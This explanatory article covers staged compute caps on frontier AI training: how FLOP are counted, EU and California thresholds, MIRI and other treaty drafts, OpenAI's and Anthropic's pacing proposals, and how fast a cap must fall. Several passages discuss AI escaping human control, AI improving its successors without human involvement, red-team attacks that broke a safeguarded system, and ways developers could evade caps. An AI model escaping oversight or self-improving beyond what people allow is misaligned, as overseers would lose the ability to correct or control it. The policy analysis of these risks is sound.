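# Staged compute limits on frontier AI training and feasibility exemptions

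## What is a staged compute limit?

A staged compute limit is a legal cap on the amount of computation a developer may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model, and it changes in steps that lawmakers announce in advance. A step can take effect on a fixed date or depend on a condition, such as proof that certain safeguards work. These proposals target frontier training, meaning runs at or near the largest scale of their time. Some would let an official grant a feasibility exemption, which is permission not to comply with a step because doing so is too expensive or technically impossible.

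No such limit on AI training appears to be in force anywhere. But governments already count training computation for a less restrictive purpose, and a limit would use the same count.

### Counting the computation

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve the output. One complete training process is called a training run. The largest part of it, pre-training, builds the model's general abilities from a huge body of data. Fine-tuning and other post-training then adapt the model to its intended uses.

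The limit is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one basic arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, not the speed at which they are performed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, it performs 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week.

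For developers who have to report a total, the European Commission (2025) sets out two methods. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the share of that peak the chips actually reach. The other method starts from the model. For many language models, the total is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens would need about 7.5×10^22 FLOP. Developers may use any method, provided they believe the result is accurate to within 30%.

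The hardware formula can also be used to calculate how much chip time a legal limit would allow. The Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. If an H100 reaches 40% of its peak, it performs about 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would then allow 2.5 billion chip-seconds, or about 690,000 chip-hours, which a thousand chips would use in 29 days.

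That figure assumes 16-bit arithmetic and no interruptions, and it changes with the assumptions. At 50% of peak, the value in the Commission's own examples, the run takes about 560,000 chip-hours. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has drafted a treaty to halt the most dangerous AI development, uses a much faster rate. It estimates that 16 H100s would perform the same 10^24 FLOP in 730 days, which implies about 10^15 FLOP per second from each chip. In practice, an H100 can get near that rate only by using less precise numbers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains that halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's output. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a limit in FLOP fixes the amount of arithmetic,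 but the number of chips and days needed depends on how a developer does it.

The choice of U can more than double a compute estimate. *Thomson: Continual Learning of Frontier Models for SovereignAI*, cited here as *Thomson* (2026), applies the Commission's formula to a model well below the frontier and reports 4.6×10^23 FLOP, from about 88,000 hours on Nvidia's newer B200 chips. The developers took their utilisation values from the training of a smaller model. Assuming a flat 30% would have made the total 2.2 times lower. Both totals are far below the European threshold, so the choice did not affect the model's legal status. For a run close to a cap, the same difference would determine whether the run was legal.

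Then there is the matter of what to include. The European Commission tells developers of the most capable models to count, as a general rule, all computation that contributes to the model's abilities. If a developer generates 100 synthetic training examples and keeps the best ten, the computation behind all 100 counts. Failed experiments do not count, and neither do safety tests. Nor does the original training of a "parent" model whose outputs teach a new one, a technique called distillation. Heim and Koessler would leave out post-training altogether. Fine-tuning, they found in 2024, usually added around 1% to the total, and developers repeat it so often that re-measuring each time would be a heavy burden. (Developers have since moved more of their computing into post-training, which weakens the first of these reasons.)

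Such choices do little harm when the count only determines who must file a report. Under a cap, developers could use any exclusion to do work that the cap would otherwise stop. A developer could train a parent model up to the limit, then use its outputs to train a second model up to the limit, and neither model's count would show the combined total. Computation used for research also goes uncounted. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, judges that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less computation in its final training run than the earlier GPT-4.5, but that its whole development, including experiments, probably took more.

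### Why regulators look at compute

Regulators care about whether a model's capabilities are dangerous, but nobody can test a model before it exists. MIRI worries that once a dangerous model does exist, it may be too late to contain it. Training compute, however, can be known beforehand. Heim and Koessler point out that leading runs often need tens of thousands of chips and cost millions of dollars, so companies work out the total compute before they start. European law relies on this, and a developer who can foresee crossing the threshold may have to notify the Commission before training is complete.

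Compute is also easy for outsiders to measure. A cloud provider can see how many chips a customer used, and for how long, without seeing the model or the data. The measure is hard to game, at least in the short run, because a developer who uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model.

The chips are scarce, and few companies can make them. According to Epoch AI, TSMC fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Three companies make most of the fast memory that the chips need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced machines for etching them. An Epoch AI study of the supply chain found that four chip designers took more than 90% of the world's supply of the fast memory and advanced packaging in 2025. A regulator can hope to track goods that so few companies handle, which it could never do with algorithms or data. But Epoch's median estimate is that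 smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. At the rate worked out above, that is enough for 660 runs of 10^24 FLOP every month.

A more basic weakness is that compute is, in Heim and Koessler's words, a very crude proxy for risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, models with fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be riskier, but they stress that none of these links is tight. The proxy also gets cruder over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute.

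### How large frontier runs are

The largest training run with a published estimate is Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. It was already the largest in September 2025, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a forecasting question about whether anyone will reach 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run a year later. A run of that size uses 500 times the 10^24 FLOP in the worked example and would occupy 100,000 H100s for nearly five months at 4×10^14 FLOP per second each.

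The true maximum is probably higher by now. Epoch estimates that frontier training compute has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, and the leading closed models of 2026 have no comparable public estimate. Growth has been uneven, as GPT-5 shows, so it would be unwise to estimate their compute by extrapolating the trend.

Compute estimates are rough for models whose makers disclose little. When Epoch AI knows a model's size and how much data it was trained on, as with Meta's Llama 3.1-405B (3.8×10^25 FLOP), it can calculate training compute directly. Otherwise, it may infer compute from the model's scores on standard tests. Epoch checked that method on models with known totals, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough to estimate a model's compute to the nearest power of ten, but not to prove that a company broke a limit.

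### Thresholds and caps

The two compute figures that matter most in current law are thresholds above which duties apply. The European Union's is 10^25 FLOP. Under the AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model above that level counts as having "high impact capabilities" unless its provider can show otherwise, and is therefore classed as having "systemic risk". The provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art.

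California's threshold is ten times higher. Senate Bill 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning. It also applies to developers who have started such a training run and intend to finish it. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release the model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. From 2027, a state agency will advise each year on whether the definition needs updating, and it must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify this.

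Neither law limits the size of a training run. A company that meets its duties may train at 10^27 or 10^28 FLOP if it can get the chips. A cap is a level of compute that nobody may exceed, however careful they are. MIRI's draft treaty would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and prohibit runs above 10^24. Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, brought xAI under laws like California's, but MIRI's cap would have prohibited its training.

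Most researchers who defend compute thresholds do not defend caps. Heim and Koessler argue that the cruder a measure is, the lighter its consequences should be. Compute should therefore identify which models need closer scrutiny, and the results of that scrutiny should determine what happens next. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise rejects feeding compute thresholds directly into high-stakes decisions. A cap uses compute in this way, so it stops a harmless model if it is large and allows a dangerous one if it is small.

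MIRI concedes that compute is only a rough measure of a model's ability, but still wants a cap. Its case depends on the claim that a dangerous model may be beyond control once it exists. If so, tests come too late, and only a rule that applies before training can help. If developers can instead train a dangerous model, test it and contain it safely, then a compute threshold that triggers tests is enough, and a cap would block useful models with no benefit. The choice between a cap and a threshold therefore depends largely on whether such a model can be controlled, which better measurement of compute will not answer.

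### Steps down and steps up

A falling cap needs a baseline, the starting quantity from which lawmakers measure the reductions. From a hypothetical baseline of 5×10^26 FLOP, a cap that halves every year would take nine years to fall below 10^24 FLOP, and one that shrinks tenfold every year would take three. Errors in the baseline carry through the whole schedule. A baseline that is 2.2 times too high, the average error of Epoch's test-score method, would cancel slightly more than one yearly halving. A government would therefore need reliable figures from the companies before it could set the first step. It would also have to choose the reference date carefully, since a company that expects its largest run to become its baseline has a reason to make that run bigger.

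A cap can also rise, starting at a level that officials consider safe and loosening as safeguards improve. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 opinion piece in Transformer, suggests testing every model above a compute threshold for dangerous abilities and raising the threshold if the tests find none. This method works badly for caps because nobody may train a model above a cap, so officials have no such models to test. The case for raising a cap has to come from models below it and from evidence about the safeguards themselves.

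A lawmaker might choose steps over an immediate ban mainly because a ban disrupts plans that companies have already paid for. Companies buy chips and reserve data centres well before a training run begins, and a published schedule lets them move that capacity to other work. Inspectors also need time to learn how to count compute and where to look. A first limit close to current practice would show whether the counting works while mistakes do little harm. Being able to adjust later limits also has some value, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take.

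MIRI draws the opposite conclusion from the same ignorance. If the danger point is unknown and may be near, a gradual reduction allows years of training at levels that could turn out to be too high. MIRI therefore sets its cap far below today's frontier from the first day. Under any falling schedule, advance notice also lets developers rush their largest runs through before the next step. A cap on training would not undo those runs. Even MIRI's draft would let people keep using models from before the agreement, including models trained with far more compute than the cap allows.

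## Who has proposed limiting frontier training, and on what schedule?

None of the leading proposals gives both a level of compute and a date for every step. The two most detailed treaty drafts set a precise cap that stays in place until officials agree to change it. OpenAI wants limits that loosen as safeguards improve, but has not said what the first limit should be. The head of Anthropic would rather make companies wait before they use a new model to help build the next one.

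### Draft treaties with a fixed cap

The earlier treaty draft, by the policy researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP. Developers working between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they follow safeguards, such as outside audits and information security rules. The ban covers possession and use as well as development, so it appears to apply to models that people already run. The treaty would take effect once two states ratified it, and any state could leave with six months' notice.

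The members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap. Miotti and Wasil expect dangerous AI to need less compute over time, so the reviews would presumably lower the cap. But their draft has no formula for the new level and no voting rule if members disagree about it. Members would also negotiate to create an international agency, which could adjust the cap. The agency might eventually lift the cap if there were compelling evidence that the agency could safely build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at most or all mental tasks.

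MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has the same cap but a different system for changing it. The cap is a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of the time. The draft also limits post-training of models that predate the agreement to 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had released many of them for anyone to download. Governments cannot recall those models, but they can try to stop people from using large amounts of compute to improve them.

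At first, the United States and China would be the only members of the Executive Council, which would govern the agreement. A technical body below it could change the caps, but either country could veto the change. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a cap immediately, but the change would last only thirty days unless the council approved it. Even below the cap, any training run above 10^22 FLOP in any member state would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only training methods on an approved list.

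Scher and colleagues regard the need for consensus as protection against short-term pressure to relax the cap, but it would obstruct tightening just as much. If the technical body found that new methods had made training with 10^24 FLOP dangerous, its head could lower the cap that day, but the old cap would return within a month if either China or the United States objected.

MIRI hopes to avoid that situation by banning research into better training methods. Each year, developers have needed about a third as much compute as the year before to reach a given level of ability, according to the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. A fixed cap would therefore soon permit the models that MIRI wants to prevent, unless methods stop improving. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. They think it is feasible here because only thousands or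 tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could keep track of them through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Some progress would probably continue anyway, so the technical body would test models trained below the cap to find out what a given amount of compute can produce.

An appendix to the draft describes how the agreement could be introduced in six stages. Scher and colleagues call this a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, and give no dates. In the first stage, the United States and China issue a joint declaration, promise not to be first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin some tracking of chips. In the second, they open secure channels between their officials, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, and warn each other before training runs above an agreed size.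 In the third, they negotiate the ban and test ways of checking how chips are used. The whole agreement takes effect in the fourth stage. The fifth is for solving the safety problems, and the sixth is for building superintelligence safely.

The stages change what the two governments disclose and promise, but training runs face no cap until stage four, when a limit of 10^24 FLOP applies all at once. Companies would get some political warning but no intermediate limit to adjust to. Scher and colleagues defend the gradual approach on the grounds that arms control has usually developed this way, and that governments can take the first steps before they are ready for the last. But they also warn that the longer governments wait, the more AI chips spread and the harder they become to track. By that reasoning, time spent on declarations would make the fourth stage more difficult.

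MIRI also considered a stricter plan that would dismantle existing chips and the factories that make them. As long as the chips exist, a country that abandoned the agreement could start a large training run quickly. Rebuilding the whole industry first might take a decade or more, which would give other countries time to intervene. MIRI's draft leaves the chips in place so that people can keep using today's AI. To discourage withdrawal, it requires a state to give twelve months' notice and, before leaving, to surrender or disable every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s.

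### A short-lived cap on chips

A government can also limit how many chips other countries acquire. The US Commerce Department set such a limit in January 2025 in its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Close allies faced few restrictions. Most other countries, apart from those under an arms embargo, could each import chips with a total processing performance of up to 790 million from 2025 through 2027. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 15,824, so the cap was about 50,000 H100s per country.

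A cap of this kind limits how fast a country can train models, not how large they can become. At 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second each, 50,000 H100s would reach MIRI's cap in 14 hours and Grok 4's training compute in about 290 days, if they were used for nothing else. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, days before companies would have had to comply with most of it. The caps are therefore an example of how to write a limit, but they provide no evidence about whether it would have worked.

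### OpenAI's limits on capability

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers could agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year, with a new international organisation backing the agreement. The proposal did not specify the rate or how to measure capability.

In November 2026, the company offered a measure. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers commit to common limits and not pass them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token in a text. Take a text of N tokens, and let p_i be the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came at position i. Then:

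perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p_i)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If the probability rises to one in four, perplexity falls to 4. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

A perplexity floor has a clear advantage over a FLOP limit. Officials would not have to keep revising it as methods improve, because it would apply whether a developer lowered perplexity with more compute or with better methods. Developers can also measure perplexity during pre-training and could stop the run when it reached the floor, which partly answers the objection that tests come too late.

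According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity does not capture the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could stop at the perplexity floor and then use post-training to make the model much more capable. He also conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. The result depends on the test text and on how a model divides it into tokens, so companies would need to use the same text and correct for differences in tokenization. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code.

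Pachocki's proposal has no schedule yet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he gave neither the first limit nor a date for it. He wants an industry standard to specify the first limit and the milestones developers must meet before they exceed that limit. His reason for haste, according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, is that AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and progress in monitoring might not keep up.

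Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, went further and called for "evolving limits" on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system, one that reliably pursues the goals people intend, might be beyond human control if people could no longer understand it. The limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards to pass each threshold. They propose that the test for the first threshold be whether people can still monitor the model.

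This is a stronger claim than Pachocki's, because his limits would last only until monitoring improved, while Altman and Brockman's would still apply after the known safety problems had been solved. It is hard to see how perplexity could be used to set Altman and Brockman's limits, because a score for predicting text does not show that a model is, say, twice as intelligent as a person, and human abilities do not grow on any scale that officials could use to decide when to raise the limit. In a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" and said that the details would matter a lot.

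The most important missing detail may be enforcement. The essay gives governments no specific role and does not explain who would check that companies comply or what would happen to those that don't. Altman has linked the plan to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed in September 2026. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Trump described the accord as "morally binding", and nobody can enforce it in court. A company that ignored the common limits could therefore overtake those that kept to them. OpenAI already complains that it cannot tell whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

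Legislation will probably be difficult to pass in the United States because Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI development. The Straits Times reports that Democratic victories in the November 2026 elections could bring more scrutiny from Congress. While Trump remains president, an agreement among companies may be easier to get than a law, but competitors who jointly agree to hold back their products risk breaking competition law.

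### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, first called for slower progress in September 2026. He wanted companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law prevented this. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his argument that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time for safety research.

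On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined five principles for legislation on frontier companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Three concern supervision: risk assessments, compulsory testing and audits, and outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. The other two would directly affect the pace of development.

One proposal is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company with a much more capable new model could not use it to advance the next frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei is mainly concerned about AI building its successor without human involvement, which he thinks could happen soon.

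Some evidence suggests that AI already speeds up this work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Noahpinion's *should we pace ai self improvement* describes a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas about an open problem in AI safety. The models achieved a 97% improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. Two researchers and one problem are too few to show how models compare with scientists in general, but the result makes Amodei's worry easier to understand.

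The effect of the wait would depend on how long a round of self-improvement would otherwise take. If each model had to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help with the next, a company could complete at most four to six rounds in a year. That would be a tight limit if a round otherwise took two weeks, but it would matter much less if a round took six months, because the company could keep using its previous model during the wait. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which would allow up to 26 rounds a year. Amodei argues that even a short delay stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and says that Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

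Because the wait applies only to "much more capable" models, a company could avoid it by releasing a series of modest upgrades that add up to a far better model. To prevent this, the law could compare each model with the last one that completed a waiting period, rather than with its immediate predecessor.

Amodei's other limit, which he prefers to a compute cap, would block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without a matching improvement in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and he suggests no values. He has welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure. The plan's structure resembles that of OpenAI's, but he wants the limits imposed by law because a single company that ignored a voluntary agreement could endanger the public.

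The proposals differ most in what they would limit and who could change the limit:

| Proposal | What it limits | First level | What would change it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | AI systems, by training compute | 10^24 FLOP | A review at least once a year | Member states, later an agency |
| Scher and colleagues | Training compute and research into methods | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for post-training older models | Tests of permitted models, and eventually proof of safety | A technical body, with American and Chinese vetoes |
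| OpenAI | Capability, measured partly by perplexity | None given | Better monitoring and other safeguards, growth in human abilities | Developers, by agreement |
| Amodei | Time before a new model helps build the next, and capability | 60 to 90 days, with no capability level given | An agency's judgement of the risk | A government agency, under law |

### Objections to pausing and to pacing

Amodei rejects the kind of halt MIRI wants. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed companies could do this safely.

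MIRI agrees with part of the first reason. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, which is why their treaty requires China to join from the start. The argument about authoritarian states therefore counts against a pause by one country, but not against a pause that both countries can verify. When Amodei called a pause infeasible, he may have been doubting that they could verify it.

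In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If not, the case against pausing depends on the benefits of AI and on the belief that companies can build it safely, and thezvi finds no explanation for that belief in Amodei's essay. The real disagreement seems to be over that belief. Someone who expects safety work to succeed within a year or two can reasonably prefer a slower pace to a halt. MIRI thinks the problem may take decades, and on that view a delay of 90 days per model achieves very little.

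Some politicians also consider Amodei's plan too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI. The ban would be permanent, so it would have no steps.

Others distrust the companies' motives. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, that is, of using fear of AI to obtain rules that would favour it over smaller competitors. Scientific American describes a similar reaction to an earlier call by Anthropic for a pause, made days after the company filed confidentially to go public. Sceptics saw the call as a way to bring regulation to frontier AI while Anthropic kept racing to develop it.

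The suspicion is reasonable, but it fits some proposals better than others. Amodei's rules would apply only to frontier companies and exempt smaller ones, so they would not directly burden the start-ups that Sacks had in mind. A common cap might even hurt the leaders, because it would stop them from advancing while others caught up. The suspicion applies more strongly to a standard that the leading companies write themselves. OpenAI proposes to measure its rivals by a number it already tracks internally, and a company that helps choose the test can favor one that suits its own models.

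### When a limit should loosen

Most of these plans expect the limits to end or relax eventually. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for a precedent in existing treaties, including agreements on nuclear weapons, warships and the ozone layer. None specifies the conditions under which its purpose is complete and the whole treaty lapses. Instead, they mostly cover cases where a country wants to leave before the goal is reached.

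Finke compares seven ways to decide when a compute cap should rise. He gives the most weight to how accurately each one shows that the danger has fallen. He then considers how much freedom it leaves governments, whether they can verify it, and whether it has worked before.

A fixed end date is easy to verify and has many precedents, but it isn't tied to safety, and companies could spend the final years preparing to race as soon as it arrives. Governments could instead lift the cap after a period without serious AI accidents. Finke points out that someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident on purpose, and that a good record under the cap would not show that larger models are safe. The cap could also remain until countries create a joint AI project, but then any country whose participation was essential could delay its end. The other options are to set no end condition, to let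 individual countries leave when extraordinary events threaten their interests, or to begin the cap now and write the conditions later.

Finke rates actual progress in safety as the most accurate condition for raising a cap, and OpenAI and Amodei also favour this kind of condition, but it is hard to define. A council of experts could judge progress, although governments may not accept its judgement. Another option is a test in which people try to make a model produce harmful output. Finke describes one system that testers attacked for 3,000 hours. None of them succeeded on all ten test cases, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. Officials who raised a cap after the first result would have acted too early. Companies would also have a strong financial incentive to pass whatever test governments chose, whether or not their models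 became safer.

Finke recommends that governments start the cap before they agree on the conditions for ending it. A new organisation would have five years to propose those conditions, which would cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the member states could not agree on them by then, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could withdraw earlier with four months' notice. He takes that figure from the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that members would have time to respond if an outsider began to build one.

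Finke's plan gives an advantage to any country that wants the cap to end. A government that wanted to resume large training runs could reject every proposed condition for five years and then refuse the extension. Under MIRI's draft, by contrast, the cap stays if the United States and China disagree. Finke suggests that a smaller group of members could approve the conditions if unanimity seems too unlikely. That would make obstruction harder, but countries outside the group would have less reason to sign.

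## How fast would a cap on training compute have to fall?

A cap meant to hold AI capabilities at a given level has to fall as fast as training methods and data improve. Published estimates of this improvement, called algorithmic progress, range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year.

### The schedule

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a reference date. Suppose methods improve by a factor of g each year, and let C(t) be the cap after t years. The largest legal run then has an effective compute of:

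E(t) = C(t) × g^t

To keep E at its starting value, the cap has to shrink as fast as methods improve:

C(t) = C(0) × g^(−t)

The time needed to reach a target is ln(C(0)/target) ÷ ln(g). A cap starting at 5×10^26 FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's training run, would have to fall by a factor of 500 to reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in both treaty drafts. Since ln(500) is 6.21, this would take about 5.7 years if g is 3, 3.5 years if g is 6, and 2.2 years if g is 16.

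| Years after the start | Cap if g = 3 | Cap if g = 6 | Cap if g = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5×10^26 | 5×10^26 | 5×10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7×10^26 | 8.3×10^25 | 3.1×10^25 |
| 2 | 5.6×10^25 | 1.4×10^25 | 2.0×10^24 |
| 3 | 1.9×10^25 | 2.3×10^24 | 1.2×10^23 |
| 4 | 6.2×10^24 | 3.9×10^23 | 7.6×10^21 |
| 5 | 2.1×10^24 | 6.4×10^22 | 4.8×10^20 |

A single H100 could perform the last figure in the right-hand column in two weeks, and nobody could police a cap that low.

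These schedules only hold effective compute constant. That would still be a large change, since *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that better chips, more investment and better methods together multiply effective compute by about ten every year. To reduce effective compute, lawmakers would have to cut the cap by more than a factor of g each year. If g is 3, halving effective compute each year requires cutting the cap sixfold each year.

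By the same arithmetic, if methods kept improving, a run at a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP would match a 5×10^26 FLOP run using today's methods after 5.7, 3.5 or 2.2 years, depending on g. MIRI assumes that its agreement would take effect in one to two years, so some of that time would pass before the cap applied. At g = 16, a two-year delay would leave about three months.

A limit set in money would have to fall a little faster, because chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the growth in compute per dollar at about 1.3 times a year. With g at 3, a spending limit would have to shrink almost fourfold each year.

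### Where the estimates come from

An early study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), found that the training compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, fell by a factor of 44 over seven years, or about 1.7 per year.

For language models, the usual figure of three comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each predicted standard test texts, including Wikipedia articles. They assumed that a model's prediction error depends on its number of parameters P and training tokens D:

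error = A/P^α + B/D^β

A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. To represent better methods, the model multiplies P and D by factors that grow exponentially with the publication date. Training compute is roughly 6 × P × D, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the two factors' growth rates. In the best fit, the compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. This means the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, usually rounded to three, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that a recalculation with updated data widened the interval for this yearly factor to between 1.5 and 64.

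Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated a sixfold gain. They combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale, then assumed that capability rises steadily with the logarithm of training compute F:

capability = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. Finding k requires models of different sizes built with the same recipe, and only three generations of Meta's Llama models provided enough data. Their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

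The weak point is k, because its estimate depends heavily on the model family used. Using Llama 2 alone gives a yearly gain of a factor of 4, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives a factor of 20. On the schedule above, the cap would reach 10^24 in 4.5 years with the Llama 2 estimate and in 2.1 years with the Llama 3.1 estimate.

The figure of 16 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and uses a simpler method. For each level on an index of test scores, the paper takes the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fits a line through them over time. The median line fell 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave 57-fold. Individual lines ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold, and some connected only two models.

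One critic of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, explained the result, because their developers seemed to have made up for inefficient methods with extra compute. The analyst removed both models, the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the objection but still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune models to do well on tests. But when asked for a forecast, the critic predicted that a year later developers would match a recent DeepSeek model with about a thirteenth of the compute.

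These estimates differ partly because the studies measure different things. The 2024 study covers only pre-training. The Rosetta Stone study includes some of the gains from post-training but excludes models trained on another model's outputs. MIRI's estimate includes both post-training gains and models trained this way, and it measures how quickly others catch up with an ability someone has already reached. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, because followers know the result is possible and can learn from the leader's model.

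The apparent importance of better methods also depends on the choice of test. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* notes that better methods look unimportant when the target is easy, because early models could reach it with slightly more compute. When the target is hard, nearly all the improvement seems to come from methods.

Other estimates fall within the same wide range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Amodei's 2025 guess of about fourfold a year. Epoch AI guesses tenfold in its newsletter, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines four estimates into a gain of about 2.5 times a year. He gives most weight to the cost of running models, which may not fall at the same rate as the cost of training them.

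For a cap that starts at the frontier, catch-up is probably the better guide at first, because larger models from before the cap would remain in use and developers working under it would be trying to match them. A schedule based on g = 3 would then be too slow. If the true figure were 6, the effective compute of the largest legal run would double every year, and after three years it would be eight times what lawmakers intended.

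Progress could slow later, however, because developers would run out of larger models to learn from and because some improvements work best at large scale. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the transformer, the design behind most current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in small runs and 26 times less in runs 30 times as large. Developers forced back to smaller runs could lose part of that advantage. The experiment's runs were far below any cap, so it is weak evidence about the frontier, but it suggests that g may not be constant.

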